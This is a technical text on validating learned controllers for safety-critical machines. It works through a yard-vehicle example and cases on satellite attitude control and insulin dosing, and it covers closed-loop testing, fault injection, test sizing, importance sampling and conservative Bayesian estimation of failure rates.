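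A bounded failure has a worst case that the designers know and have limited. If the yard vehicle detects a person only 14 m ahead on wet ground, it hits them at 7.4 m/s from an initial speed of 10 m/s, but at 3.7 m/s from an initial speed of 8 m/s. Lowering the speed limit from 10 m/s to 8 m/s therefore halves the impact speed without any improvement to the model.

A detectable failure gives the system or a person a chance to respond. If a camera stops sending images, the vehicle can detect the loss and brake at once. But if a model reports a clear path with high confidence while a person is standing in it, there is no sign that anything is wrong. Assessors should therefore set a much tighter limit on silent misses than on lost output, even though both are failures of the same component.

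Recovery depends on the time available. The model can recover from a miss at 60 m, but a miss at 25 m on wet ground leaves no time for delay. Recovery also has to work in the conditions that caused the failure. Handing over to a human operator helps little if the operator needs ten seconds to understand the situation and the vehicle will reach the obstacle in three.

Failures are also easier to accept when they are not concentrated in one group of people or one kind of situation, though an even spread does not justify a high rate. The FAA cautions that designers usually need at least two principles of fail-safe design. A slow vehicle that brakes whenever its camera goes blank can still hit a person its model fails to detect.

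## Testing the controller in the loop

On wet ground, the yard vehicle is allowed to fail in at most one of every 10,000 encounters. Its developers could start with an open-loop test, running the model on recorded camera images and counting the late detections. This test takes little effort but leaves out feedback. A closed-loop test includes feedback, but it takes more effort and usually depends on a simulator, which has errors of its own.

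### How feedback changes the size of an error

Suppose the yard vehicle also steers by a learned model, which processes ten images a second and pushes the vehicle 1 cm too far left with each one. If *e*ₖ is the vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane after image *k*, then

*e*ₖ₊₁ = *a* × *e*ₖ + 1 cm,

where *a* depends on how the model responds when the vehicle is off centre. If the model steers back towards the centre, so that *a* is 0.9, the offset levels off at 10 cm. If the model steers slightly the wrong way, *a* might be 1.1, and the offset reaches 1.6 m after three seconds. An open-loop test on images recorded from the centre of the lane gives an error of 1 cm in both cases.

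The order of errors also matters. A planned path that is always 20 cm too far left has the same average error as one that jumps between 20 cm left and 20 cm right, but the second makes the steering swing back and forth. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) warns that this kind of inconsistency over time can destabilise the control input.

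Open-loop tests can also be too harsh. If the recorded driver passed a parked trailer on the left and the model would pass it safely on the right, the test records a large error. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists this as one reason open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. It adds that closed-loop results depend on the simulator's physics, the details of the control law and chance events in each scenario. The survey recommends using both a test on real recordings and a closed-loop test in which other road users react.

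### How well open-loop scores predict driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla and colleagues (2018) trained a varied set of models to drive in a simulated city and compared each model's prediction error on recorded data with how well it drove. The correlation was weak. Some models with very low error drove disastrously, and some with relatively high error drove well. The correlation was especially weak for images from a single forward-facing camera on an expert's route, and adding images from side-mounted cameras improved it. The side images show roughly what a vehicle sees when it has begun to drift off centre, so they partly test how the model responds to drifting.

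In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) looked at individual safety violations in automated driving and found that open-loop tests missed many that closed-loop tests detected. But large open-loop errors always led to severe violations in the closed loop. This fits with the earlier result if a high average error can consist of many small errors that feedback corrects. The findings suggest that developers can use an open-loop test to reject a model, but not to approve one. To save money, Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for situations in which open-loop tests were accurate enough to replace closed-loop ones, but could not identify any.

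Newer open-loop scores predict closed-loop performance better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) collected published results for driving systems on the open-loop benchmark NAVSIM and the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. For the eight systems with complete results on both, the overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.90, although some systems ranked differently on the two. NAVSIM's measure of progress along the route had a correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop score, but its collision measure had a correlation of only 0.45. With eight systems, a correlation of 0.45 could easily be due to chance. The closed-loop score also penalises slow driving and timeouts, so the low figure does not show that the collision measure is bad at predicting collisions.

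A controller can avoid collisions by hardly moving, and an open-loop test may not reveal this. *WorkIng* (2026) tested two driving models in simulated highway work zones. Their overall closed-loop scores differed by only 0.02, but one completed more of its route by driving more aggressively, while the other had fewer infractions. In an open-loop test, the recording fixes how far the car gets, so this difference cannot appear.

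### Injecting errors on purpose

Developers can also find out which errors matter by adding them to a running simulation. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) did this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* for a car crossing a one-way street. Five other vehicles had the right of way and accelerated to as much as 54 km/h. A simple rule-based controller predicted gaps in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to reach the middle of one.

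The researchers altered the information that passed from perception to control in six ways, with error probabilities from 1 to 50 percent. A random draw decided whether an intermittent error occurred in each cycle of about 14.5 milliseconds, while a single draw at the start decided whether a permanent error would affect the whole run. Cars collided in about 1 percent of the 8,695 baseline runs and in 3 to 4 percent of the 9,661 runs in which errors could occur.

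| Injected error | Odds of a collision compared with baseline | Average reduction in smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle missed | 5.20 times | 1.42 m |
| Region of up to 60° blocked from view | 4.92 times | 1.85 m |
| Positions rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.52 times | 1.72 m |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 times | 1.60 m |
| Information delayed by 0.29 s or 0.58 s | 1.81 times | 1.11 m |
| Distances to the junction scaled up or down | 1.46 times, not statistically significant | 1.52 m |

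The same kind of error could be harmless or dangerous depending on its size and direction. A delay of 0.29 s had no detectable effect on the odds of a collision, but a delay of 0.58 s tripled them. Rotating the perceived positions 25° to the right raised the odds sevenfold, while rotations to the left made no significant difference. Hiding the third vehicle or adding a phantom vehicle in its place was associated with fewer collisions than the baseline. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these differences to the layout of the junction and the traffic, so their ranking of errors may not hold at another junction.

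With every type of error, the distance to the nearest vehicle was also smaller than in the baseline runs, where it averaged 8.62 m. Nascimento and colleagues regard this as a hidden risk that collision counts miss. The 0.29 s delay, for instance, cut the distance by 0.95 m. But the reduction hardly depended on how often errors occurred, since it was 1.62 m at an error probability of 1 percent and 1.77 m at 50 percent. In the permanent setting at 1 percent, about 99 of every 100 runs contained no error, so something other than the errors probably contributed to the difference. The collision results are more convincing, because the odds of a collision did not change significantly at 1 percent but were 8.5 times the baseline at 50 percent.

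The yard vehicle's developers could use the same technique to check their calculated failure thresholds. They calculated that the vehicle can tolerate a delay of 0.5 s when a person is in view at 30 m on wet ground. If injected delays of 0.4 s already cause collisions, the calculation is missing something, such as the time the brakes take to build up pressure.

### From simulation to the working yard

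Tests normally move from simulation towards real operation, and each stage adds real parts.

| Stage | Real parts | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The controller's software | Behaviour in thousands of encounters, including collisions | Anything the simulator models wrongly or leaves out |
| Hardware in the loop | The vehicle's computer and wiring, sometimes its brakes | Delays, overload and lost messages | How the camera performs in real rain or low sun |
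| Restricted trial | The whole vehicle, with dummies in a closed area | Real grip, light and sensor noise | How workers behave around the vehicle |
| Full trial | The vehicle at work, with a supervisor | The actual mix of conditions and people | Rare failures, because the hours are few |

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real controller hardware exchanges signals with a simulated machine. The yard vehicle's model might need 0.1 s for each image in simulation, but 0.4 s on the vehicle's own computer when it is hot and storing data. The extra 0.3 s would use up more than half of the tolerance on wet ground. Medical engineers use similar rigs. *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* describes one that connects an open-source insulin controller to a real-time simulation of a patient. After a simulated meal with 75 g of carbohydrate, the controller kept blood glucose in the target range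 87.2 percent of the time, compared with 88.8 percent for a standard method of calculating doses. A test with one meal can show that the loop works, but it provides little evidence of how the controller would handle unusual meals or patients.

A simulator can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. In 2008, the University of Virginia and the University of Padova introduced a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. According to *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials*, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it as a substitute for preclinical trials of insulin pumps controlled by a closed-loop algorithm. Developers still had to test the pumps on people.

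To check the yard simulator, testers can drive the real vehicle, feed the same commands into the simulator and compare stopping distances and detection times. They need to do this separately for each condition, since a simulator that is accurate on dry ground may be inaccurate on wet ground. If the real deceleration in the wet is 2.2 m/s² instead of the assumed 2.5 m/s², the stopping distance grows from 25 m to 27.7 m, and the tolerable delay for a person in view at 30 m falls from 0.5 s to 0.23 s. Every simulated run with a delay between those two figures would pass when it should fail.

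### Choosing the scenarios

The simplest test plan is a grid, which covers every combination of the chosen conditions. A grid is easy to agree on in advance and hard for developers to manipulate. However, the number of tests grows quickly with each new parameter, and a grid with wide bands can miss a narrow range of conditions in which the controller fails.

Testers can save runs by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. Five parameters with four bands each have 1,024 full combinations, but 16 well-chosen scenarios can include each pair, such as "wet ground" with "worn tyres", exactly once. Covering every set of three values takes 64 scenarios. Pairs may not be enough, however. With worn tyres on wet ground, the yard vehicle can tolerate a late detection at 8 m/s but not at 10 m/s. If the only scenario with wet ground and worn tyres uses a low speed, the test will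 miss the problem.

An adaptive search uses the results so far to decide what to run next. One common version works like this:

1. Choose the parameters and take their ranges from the operational design domain. For the yard these might be grip, the height of the sun, the brightness of the person's clothing and the distance at which they come into view.
2. Choose a measure of how close a run came to failure, such as the spare stopping distance, which is negative if the vehicle needed more room than it had.
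3. Run a few dozen scenarios spread across the ranges.
4. Fit a statistical model that predicts the measure for scenarios nobody has run, along with the uncertainty of each prediction.
5. Run the scenario with the lowest plausible margin, either because the predicted margin is small or because the prediction is very uncertain.
6. Add the result, refit the model and repeat steps 4 and 5 until the budget runs out.
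7. Vary each failure slightly to find how far the region of failure extends, then search elsewhere for others.

The measure in step 2 should be continuous. If the search records only whether there was a collision, a thousand safe runs all get the same score, which gives no indication of where to search next. Nascimento and colleagues note that existing search tools often use the smallest distance between vehicles for this reason. Testers should also reproduce some of the failures on a track, because the search will find faults in the simulator as readily as in the controller.

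The share of scenarios that fail in a search depends on where the search looks, so it cannot be used as the failure rate in the yard. Suppose a search runs 300 scenarios and 60 fail, all with a person in dark overalls in low sun on wet ground. If one real encounter in 20,000 is of this kind and half of those fail, this cause alone produces 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ failures per encounter, more than the whole target of 2 × 10⁻⁵. If such encounters are ten times rarer, it produces an eighth of the target. The search result is 20 percent in both cases. A search that finds no failures does not show that the rate is low either, because it may have missed a narrow set of conditions that workers encounter every day.

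To estimate a failure rate, testers need to draw scenarios at random with known probabilities, so that they can weight the results by how often each kind of scenario occurs in service. They can still use the search to identify conditions that need their own estimate.

### Scoring a run

"No collision" is too coarse a score. These four runs all take place on wet ground at 10 m/s, and nobody is hurt in any of them.

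| Run | Spare distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Person detected at 29 m, stands still | 4 m | Pass |
| Person detected at 26 m, stands still | 1 m | Pass, with a small margin to log |
| Person detected at 22 m, jumps clear | −3 m | Failure: late detection |
| Vehicle brakes to a stop for a shadow with a truck 8 m behind, and the truck swerves | −2 m | Failure: false braking |

In the third run, the vehicle would have hit the person at 3.9 m/s if they had stayed where they were. Their reaction prevented the injury, and the controller should get no credit for it. In simulation, testers can check this by repeating the run with the person standing still.

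How the simulator moves other road users therefore affects the score. *DriveE2E* (2025) compares the options. Vehicles that follow recorded paths move realistically and repeatably, but they do not react to the vehicle under test. Vehicles controlled by an algorithm can react, though sometimes unrealistically. A vehicle that reacts may swerve and prevent a crash that a bad controller would have caused, while a recorded one may hit a car that a good controller has stopped for a valid reason. Testers can run important scenarios both ways and examine any that the controller passes in only one.

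A controller can also pass a test because of lucky timing. If a person steps out 0.1 s earlier or later, a near miss may turn into a collision. Testers can repeat a run 100 times with small random changes to the timing, grip and sensor noise. A scenario that passes as recorded but fails in 30 of those repeats needs investigation. Testers should also record whether the vehicle finished its job, because a vehicle can avoid most collisions by stopping unnecessarily, for example at every shadow.

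### A learned controller in orbit

The University of Würzburg took a trained policy from simulation to a restricted trial in space. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to turn a satellite to a commanded orientation. The 4.2 kg satellite, InnoCube, turns by speeding up or slowing down three small wheels. They trained the network entirely in simulation, varying the satellite's resistance to turning by 15 percent above and below its normal value. To make the simulated sensors realistic, they added noise a fifth greater than they had measured on a ground copy of the satellite in a vacuum chamber. The first test in orbit took place on 30 October 2025, and the university describes it as the first of its kind (*World Premiere in Space*, 2025).

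The wheels can reach 16,400 revolutions per minute, but operators first limited them to 1,000 on two axes and 500 on the third, and later raised the limits to 1,500 and 700. At first, operators ran the tests live while the satellite was in radio contact, for at most about 12 minutes at a time. They later allowed unsupervised experiments of up to 15 minutes.

A separate program called the Safety Cage, which follows a design in the ECSS handbook, checked the satellite's data against fixed limits. For example, if the satellite turned faster than 20° per second about any axis, the program would switch off the learned controller and leave the satellite idle. Idling was a safe fallback because InnoCube's solar panels produce enough power even while it tumbles. The Safety Cage never had to intervene, which is a good sign for the controller but means the flights did not test the switch to idling.

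The results also show that a simulator can be wrong about one property and right about another. In one experiment, the satellite repeated the same turn six times after an initial manoeuvre. It settled to within 1° of the target in 36 to 38 s in simulation, but took 44 to 96 s in orbit. The real wheels sometimes did not respond to commands at low speed, which the simulator did not model. Once settled, the satellite stayed within 1° on every axis both in simulation and in orbit. The longer settling time may not matter for a satellite that has minutes to turn, but a braking controller with a similar gap between simulation and reality would fail.

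Djebko and colleagues chose not to correct the simulator with data from orbit, because they wanted to show that the network could handle unexpected conditions. In a qualification programme, the developers should correct the simulator and repeat the simulated tests.

The satellite's conventional controller reached the 1° target in three of seven manoeuvres in the same experiment. However, its engineers had tuned it for a mission that needed accuracy of only about 17°, so the comparison was uneven. Both controllers relied on gyroscopes to estimate changes in orientation, without an outside reference such as a star tracker. The test therefore measured how well each controller followed the satellite's own estimate, and would not have revealed an error in that estimate.

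### A neural network that doses insulin

An automated insulin system measures glucose, calculates a dose and delivers it through a pump. The dose then affects later measurements. The University of Virginia built a neural network to do the same job as its existing controller, which calculated doses by predicting glucose with a mathematical model, but with less computation. The university's trial protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), lists three earlier randomised trials of the original controller, so the new trial could concentrate on what changed when the network replaced it.

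The trial's registry entry, the University of Virginia's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, describes a randomised crossover design. Each of 15 adults with type 1 diabetes used both controllers for 18 hours, in random order, with the same meals and activities. Comparing each person with themselves removes much of the variation between patients, which would otherwise hide a small difference between the controllers in a group this small.

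The trial excluded people with a recent severe episode of low blood sugar, a seizure disorder or significant heart disease. Participants stayed in a hotel under supervision, and the University of Virginia's consent form banned alcohol and tobacco during the session. They used their own commercial insulin systems before and after the sessions.

The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports that blood glucose was in the target range 86 percent of the time with the network and 87 percent with the original controller. The network needed about a sixth of the computation. According to the registry entry, the trial was too small to test formally whether the network was at least nearly as good as the original controller. The network also ran for only 270 hours in total, which is too short to detect rare errors reliably. If it made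 a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours on average, there would be a 76 percent chance of seeing none in the trial.

The university then tested a much smaller network in a system that also doses for meals without the user reporting them. It again began with a supervised stage, telling participants that staff, including nurses, would be with them around the clock for three days and two nights (University of Virginia, 2024). *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) describes the next stage, in which six adults used the system for a week of everyday life and their usual treatment for another week.

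This follow-up combined closed-loop and open-loop evidence well. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that participants spent 1.6 percent of the time below 70 mg/dL. Afterwards, the researchers compared the network's small automatic doses with those the original algorithm would have given. The doses differed by less than 0.032 units of insulin in 99 percent of cases, and did not differ at all when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, where extra insulin is most dangerous. The comparison covers only the glucose patterns that six people produced in a week, so it cannot show how the network would dose in other patterns.

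## Estimating the failure rate in each operating condition

A 270-hour trial like the insulin study's is too short to show whether a controller fails once in 10,000 encounters. Testing against a limit that strict requires tens of thousands of encounters in each operating condition, and testers can still reach the wrong answer if they combine the results carelessly.

### Weighting each rate by exposure

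If *p*ᵢ is the share of encounters that take place in condition *i* and λᵢ is the controller's true failure rate there, the overall failure rate is

λ = *p*₁λ₁ + *p*₂λ₂ + … + *p*ₙλₙ.

Suppose the yard vehicle's controller fails in 10⁻⁵ of dry encounters and 10⁻³ of wet ones. It meets the dry limit of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ but exceeds the wet limit of 10⁻⁴ tenfold. With 10 percent of encounters on wet ground, the overall rate is

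0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁴,

which is more than five times the agreed target of 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the testers work mainly in good weather, so that only 1 percent of their encounters are wet, they should expect a rate of

0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ = 1.99 × 10⁻⁵,

and the same controller appears to meet the target.

The mistake is pooling the results. In a million test encounters with this mix, the testers would expect about ten failures in 990,000 dry encounters and ten in 10,000 wet ones. If they calculate a rate for each surface and weight it by the yard's own exposure, they get 1.09 × 10⁻⁴ again. The tests therefore don't have to match the yard's weather, but the testers have to record the condition in every run. If a faulty rain sensor labelled 10,000 of the dry runs as wet, the estimated wet rate would fall by half.

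*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) also includes severity in the sum, multiplying each scenario's failure probability by the scenario's likelihood and by the harm a failure would cause. A collision with a person at 5 m/s would then count for more than a bump against a pallet.

Pooling hides weak conditions in real data too. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an object detector on 10,000 street images and sorted the results by weather and time of day. The detector found 65 percent of the people, both overall and in clear daylight. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 of 22 people, or 23 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 8 to 45 percent, which is too wide for a useful estimate, but all of it is below 65 percent, which is enough to show that the overall rate does not apply in those conditions.

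Herd and colleagues give each condition its own probability distribution, which narrows as observations accumulate. They then combine the distributions, weighting each by how often its condition occurs. For people, the combined estimate was the same as the pooled one but about 21 times as uncertain, because the pooled estimate did not reflect the shortage of data in rare conditions or the uncertainty about how rare they are.

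### The same perception failure in different driving states

Exposure also affects which perception failures a developer should fix first. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) modelled a car that moves at random among eight states, defined by whether it is driving fast (above 15 m/s) or slowly, whether it is at an intersection or driving "freely" between intersections, and whether there is a hazard that requires braking. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars change state. When a hazard arises, the car may detect it immediately or only after a delay. A late detection can end in an accident, which they classed as serious at high speed and minor at low speed.

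In one study, perception missed hazards in only one of four hazardous states at a time, with the same small probability in each case. These failures raised the probability of an accident more in free driving than at intersections when the car was at high speed, and more at intersections when it was at low speed. When perception missed hazards with a probability of 10⁻³ in all four states, the car had about a 0.1 percent chance of a serious accident and a 0.12 percent chance of a minor one in 9,100 hours, or slightly over a year of non-stop driving. With a probability of 10⁻⁴, both chances were about a tenth as high.

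Exposure probably explains much of the difference at high speed. In the recordings, cars had to start braking 2,870 times during fast, free driving, but only twice while driving fast through an intersection. The ranking may therefore change on other roads. The accident probabilities are less reliable than the ranking, because Popov and colleagues had no data on how often a late detection leads to an accident and had to try a range of values.

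### How many trials without a failure?

The simplest test plan sets a number of trials and requires the controller to complete them all without failing. If the failure rate is λ and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − λ)ⁿ. Testers choose *n* so that a controller exactly at the limit would have only a 5 percent chance of passing:

*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − λ) ≈ 3/λ.

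The wet limit of 10⁻⁴ requires about 30,000 trials and the dry limit of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ about 270,000. ISO 21448 uses the same reasoning for road vehicles, with distance in place of trials. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the standard's rule for this distance as −ln(α) divided by the acceptable rate, where α is the accepted chance of passing a system at the limit, and stresses that the test route must cover the relevant hazardous scenarios. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) found that neither counting miles nor counting scenarios is always better.

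The resulting "95 percent confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent (*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020). People often misread this as a 95 percent probability that the true rate is below the limit.

One vehicle working in the yard has about 4,500 dry and 500 wet encounters a year, so either test would take it 60 years. Staged encounters at one a minute would take 500 hours on wet ground and 4,500 hours on dry ground. That is expensive but possible, provided the staged encounters resemble the real ones.

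The wet test would almost certainly reject the controller with a wet failure rate of 10⁻³, since it would fail about 30 times. But the dry test would usually reject it as well, even though its dry rate of 10⁻⁵ is within the limit. Its chance of getting through 270,000 trials without a failure is

(1 − 10⁻⁵)²⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻²·⁷ ≈ 7 percent.

To have a 90 percent chance of passing, a controller would need a dry failure rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁷, nearly 30 times lower than the limit.

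Allowing one failure makes good controllers more likely to pass, but the testers then need about 427,000 dry trials for the same confidence. A controller with a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ would pass this test 79 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent if no failures were allowed. A controller just under the limit would pass only about 7 percent of the time. Before testing starts, the parties have to agree on the permitted number of failures and on what happens after a rejection. If the developers may repeat the test, a controller exactly at the limit has a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

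### Successive images are not separate trials

A trial in these calculations is one encounter, which may contain dozens of camera images. Counting each image as a trial would make the test look much larger than it is, because the outcomes of neighbouring images are not independent.

The probability of a late detection depends heavily on whether misses are independent. If one requires ten consecutive misses and the model misses people in 1 percent of images, the probability is 10⁻²⁰ with independent misses, but about 10⁻³ if the model persistently misses one person in a thousand. The average miss rate can be 1 percent in both cases, so measuring it more precisely would not reveal the difference. To find it, testers have to follow each person through the whole encounter.

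*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why failures cluster. Inputs usually change gradually, so a system that receives an input it handles badly tends to keep receiving similar ones for a while. A first failure may also corrupt the program's internal state, or conditions may steadily worsen, as when an aircraft flies into rough weather.

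Correlation also makes a data set less informative than its size suggests. If a test set holds *m* images of each person, and the outcomes for two images of the same person have correlation ρ, then *n* images are worth about

*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 50 images of each of 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.5, the 50,000 images are worth about 2,000.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count each decision of a safety monitor, rather than each sensor reading, as one trial. They keep separate counts for narrow sets of conditions, such as dry urban roads by day within one speed band. They note that these decisions are only approximately independent. Whole encounters in the yard can also depend on one another. A thousand wet encounters staged in one afternoon share the same light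 and puddles, and perhaps the same dummy, so testers should spread them over many days and places and vary who or what steps out.

### Importance sampling

Random encounters are an inefficient way to measure a rare cause of failure, because nearly all of them have nothing to do with it. Importance sampling draws difficult encounters more often than they really occur and then corrects for this with weights. If *p*(*x*) is the real probability of encounter *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the probability with which the testers draw it, the estimated failure rate from *N* runs is

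(1/*N*) × sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the runs that failed.

In the earlier search example, people in dark overalls in low sun on wet ground accounted for one encounter in 20,000, and the controller failed to avoid half of them. If testers simulate 10,000 ordinary encounters, they will see an average of 0.5 encounters of this kind. If they instead draw half of the runs from this group, about 2,500 runs will fail. Each failure has a weight of (1/20,000)/(1/2), or 1/10,000. The estimate is 2,500/(10,000 × 10,000) = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is this group's correct contribution to the overall failure rate.

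This efficiency depends on knowing *p*(*x*). If dark overalls are twice as common in the yard as the testers believe, the estimate will be half what it should be. Testers usually need a simulator to produce so many rare encounters, so the simulated vehicle also has to fail where the real one would.

The testers must also give every kind of failure a reasonable chance of appearing in the simulated runs. Suppose the controller always hits people who crouch behind pallets, and that such people appear in one real encounter in 10,000 but only one simulated run in a million. A campaign of 10,000 runs has a 99 percent chance of including none of them, in which case these failures add nothing to the estimated failure rate. If one run does include such a person, its weight of 100 adds 1 percentage point to the estimate, a hundred times too much. The estimate is correct on average over many campaigns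 but far off in any single one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on language models, calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can ruin an estimate even when the sampling produces plenty of failures.

Adaptive methods adjust *q* as results come in. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates of probabilities from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵ in numerical examples, a range that includes both of the yard's limits. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes two adaptive methods that found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary random testing had found none. This result doesn't show how accurately the methods estimate failure rates.

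### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers normally have some reason to trust a controller before its final test, such as simulation results or a separate safety mechanism that engineers have verified. In Bayesian inference, the assessor expresses these existing beliefs as a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. But an assessor can rarely justify a complete distribution, and when a test produces few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on details of the prior that the assessor chose arbitrarily.

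Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In the version that Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, developed, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, along with a lowest rate that is technically possible. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least support to the claim. After *n* trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is within a limit *L* is then

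θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *L*)ⁿ).

The worst prior puts all the remaining doubt just above the limit, where an unacceptable controller is hardest to tell from an acceptable one.

Suppose the developers aimed for a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ in the wet, where the limit is 10⁻⁴. The classical calculation requires 30,000 failure-free trials to reach 95 percent confidence that the rate is within the limit. An assessor already 90 percent confident that the developers had achieved their aim would need only about 8,300. One who was 50 percent confident would need about 33,000, and one who was 10 percent confident about 57,000. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for road deaths. To show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a death, while theirs requires 69 million with strong prior confidence and 476 million with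 weak prior confidence.

The reduction in trials is justified only if the prior confidence is. If the 90 percent came from a simulator that overestimated the grip on wet ground, 8,300 trials would be too few. The method also cannot support a limit stricter than the engineering goal, however long the test, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the failure rate is below that goal.

Evidence from one condition can sometimes support a claim about another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a vehicle that has driven through a winter without failing and will now drive in summer. In its example, the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off with more winter data. The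 yard's assessor could similarly use wet trials to support a claim about dry ground, but dry trials would do little to support a claim about wet ground, since nobody has reason to believe that wet ground is at least as safe.

Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can make two kinds of error, intervening needlessly or failing to intervene. If the assessor knows which kind occurred, but had not ruled out that a good monitor would practically never make that kind of error, a single failure during the test reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. If the assessor can justify a small minimum rate for each kind of error, confidence can recover, but in one example this takes about 10¹³ further decisions, about a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignored the kind of error would calculate.

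The zero comes from an extreme prior that few people would hold. The comparison still gives the yard's testers a good reason to record whether each failure was a late detection or false braking, because leaving out the failure types makes the controller look better than the full record would. If the types are missing, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest value.

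Salako and Zhao apply the method to cases where the assessor doubts that test outcomes are independent. If the assessor thinks outcomes might cluster, a growing series of successes at first raises the worst-case confidence and eventually lowers it. A very long series could come from a reliable system, but also from an unreliable one that was given only easy cases, or from a test that misses failures. A few isolated failures can then justify more confidence than none, because they are evidence against clustering.

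### The exceedance rate

Many learned components output a number, such as a distance or a position, and make a small error every time. An average can hide a few large errors, so Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Torino written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, proposes a different measure, the exceedance rate. For a safety threshold τ,

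exceedance rate = (number of samples with an error larger than τ)/(number of samples).

The rate estimates the probability of failure only if the data are representative, the reference answers are accurate, conditions stay the same over time, and errors above τ cause failures. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy for a controller like the yard vehicle's, because the tolerable error depends on the speed and the surface. Testers of such a controller would need a separate τ for each condition.

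Dalla Corte proposes limits for the whole test set and looser ones for the conditions in which the model does worst.

| Worst effect of a misleading output | Limit over all samples | Limit in the worst conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10% less a margin | 15% |
| Major | 5% less a margin | 7.5% |

The argument for the looser limits is that the aircraft spends little time in such conditions, and the argument for the yard's wet limit is similar. If the model exceeds these limits, the developers must improve it or remove those conditions from the operational design domain.

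The worst conditions also tend to have the fewest samples. In an example from the thesis, the model exceeds the threshold in 4.8 percent of 96 samples recorded at night with visibility below 1 km. That is within the 7.5 percent limit, but a model with a true rate of 8 percent would produce five or fewer exceedances in 96 independent samples about one time in five. The thesis requires no margin below the limit, so a model whose true rate is too high could pass by luck.

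For the test set as a whole, the margin allows for worse performance on unseen data. Dalla Corte requires that the true failure probability differ from the measured rate by more than the margin with a probability of at most 0.0001, and lets developers choose how to calculate it. One option is Hoeffding's inequality, which *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) lists among the bounds that make no assumption about the distribution of the data. For a fixed model and *n* independent samples, the chance of a difference larger than *m* is at most 2e^(−2*nm*²). A margin of 1 percentage point therefore requires

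*n* = ln(2/0.0001)/(2 × 0.01²) ≈ 49,500 samples.

The developers must not have used these samples to train or choose the model. The inequality is practical for failure-rate limits of a few percent but not for very low limits, since a margin of 10⁻⁵ would require about 50 billion samples.

### Percentages per sample and limits per hour

A limit of 5 percent per sample is far looser than aviation's limit for a major failure condition, which is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. A model that produces five outputs a second produces 18,000 an hour, so if 5 percent exceed the threshold, there are 900 exceedances an hour. The two limits are compatible only if a single exceedance is harmless. Dalla Corte therefore treats the percentages as requirements on the model alone, to be combined with monitors, fallbacks and restrictions on use.

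As a possible next step, the thesis converts the exceedance rate *p* into a failure rate per hour. If the function fails only after *k* consecutive exceedances, and the model produces *N* outputs an hour, the estimate is (*N*/*k*) × *p*ᵏ. With *p* at 5 percent, *N* at 18,000 and *k* at 8 (1.6 s of bad outputs), the estimated rate is about 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, well within the limit for a major condition.

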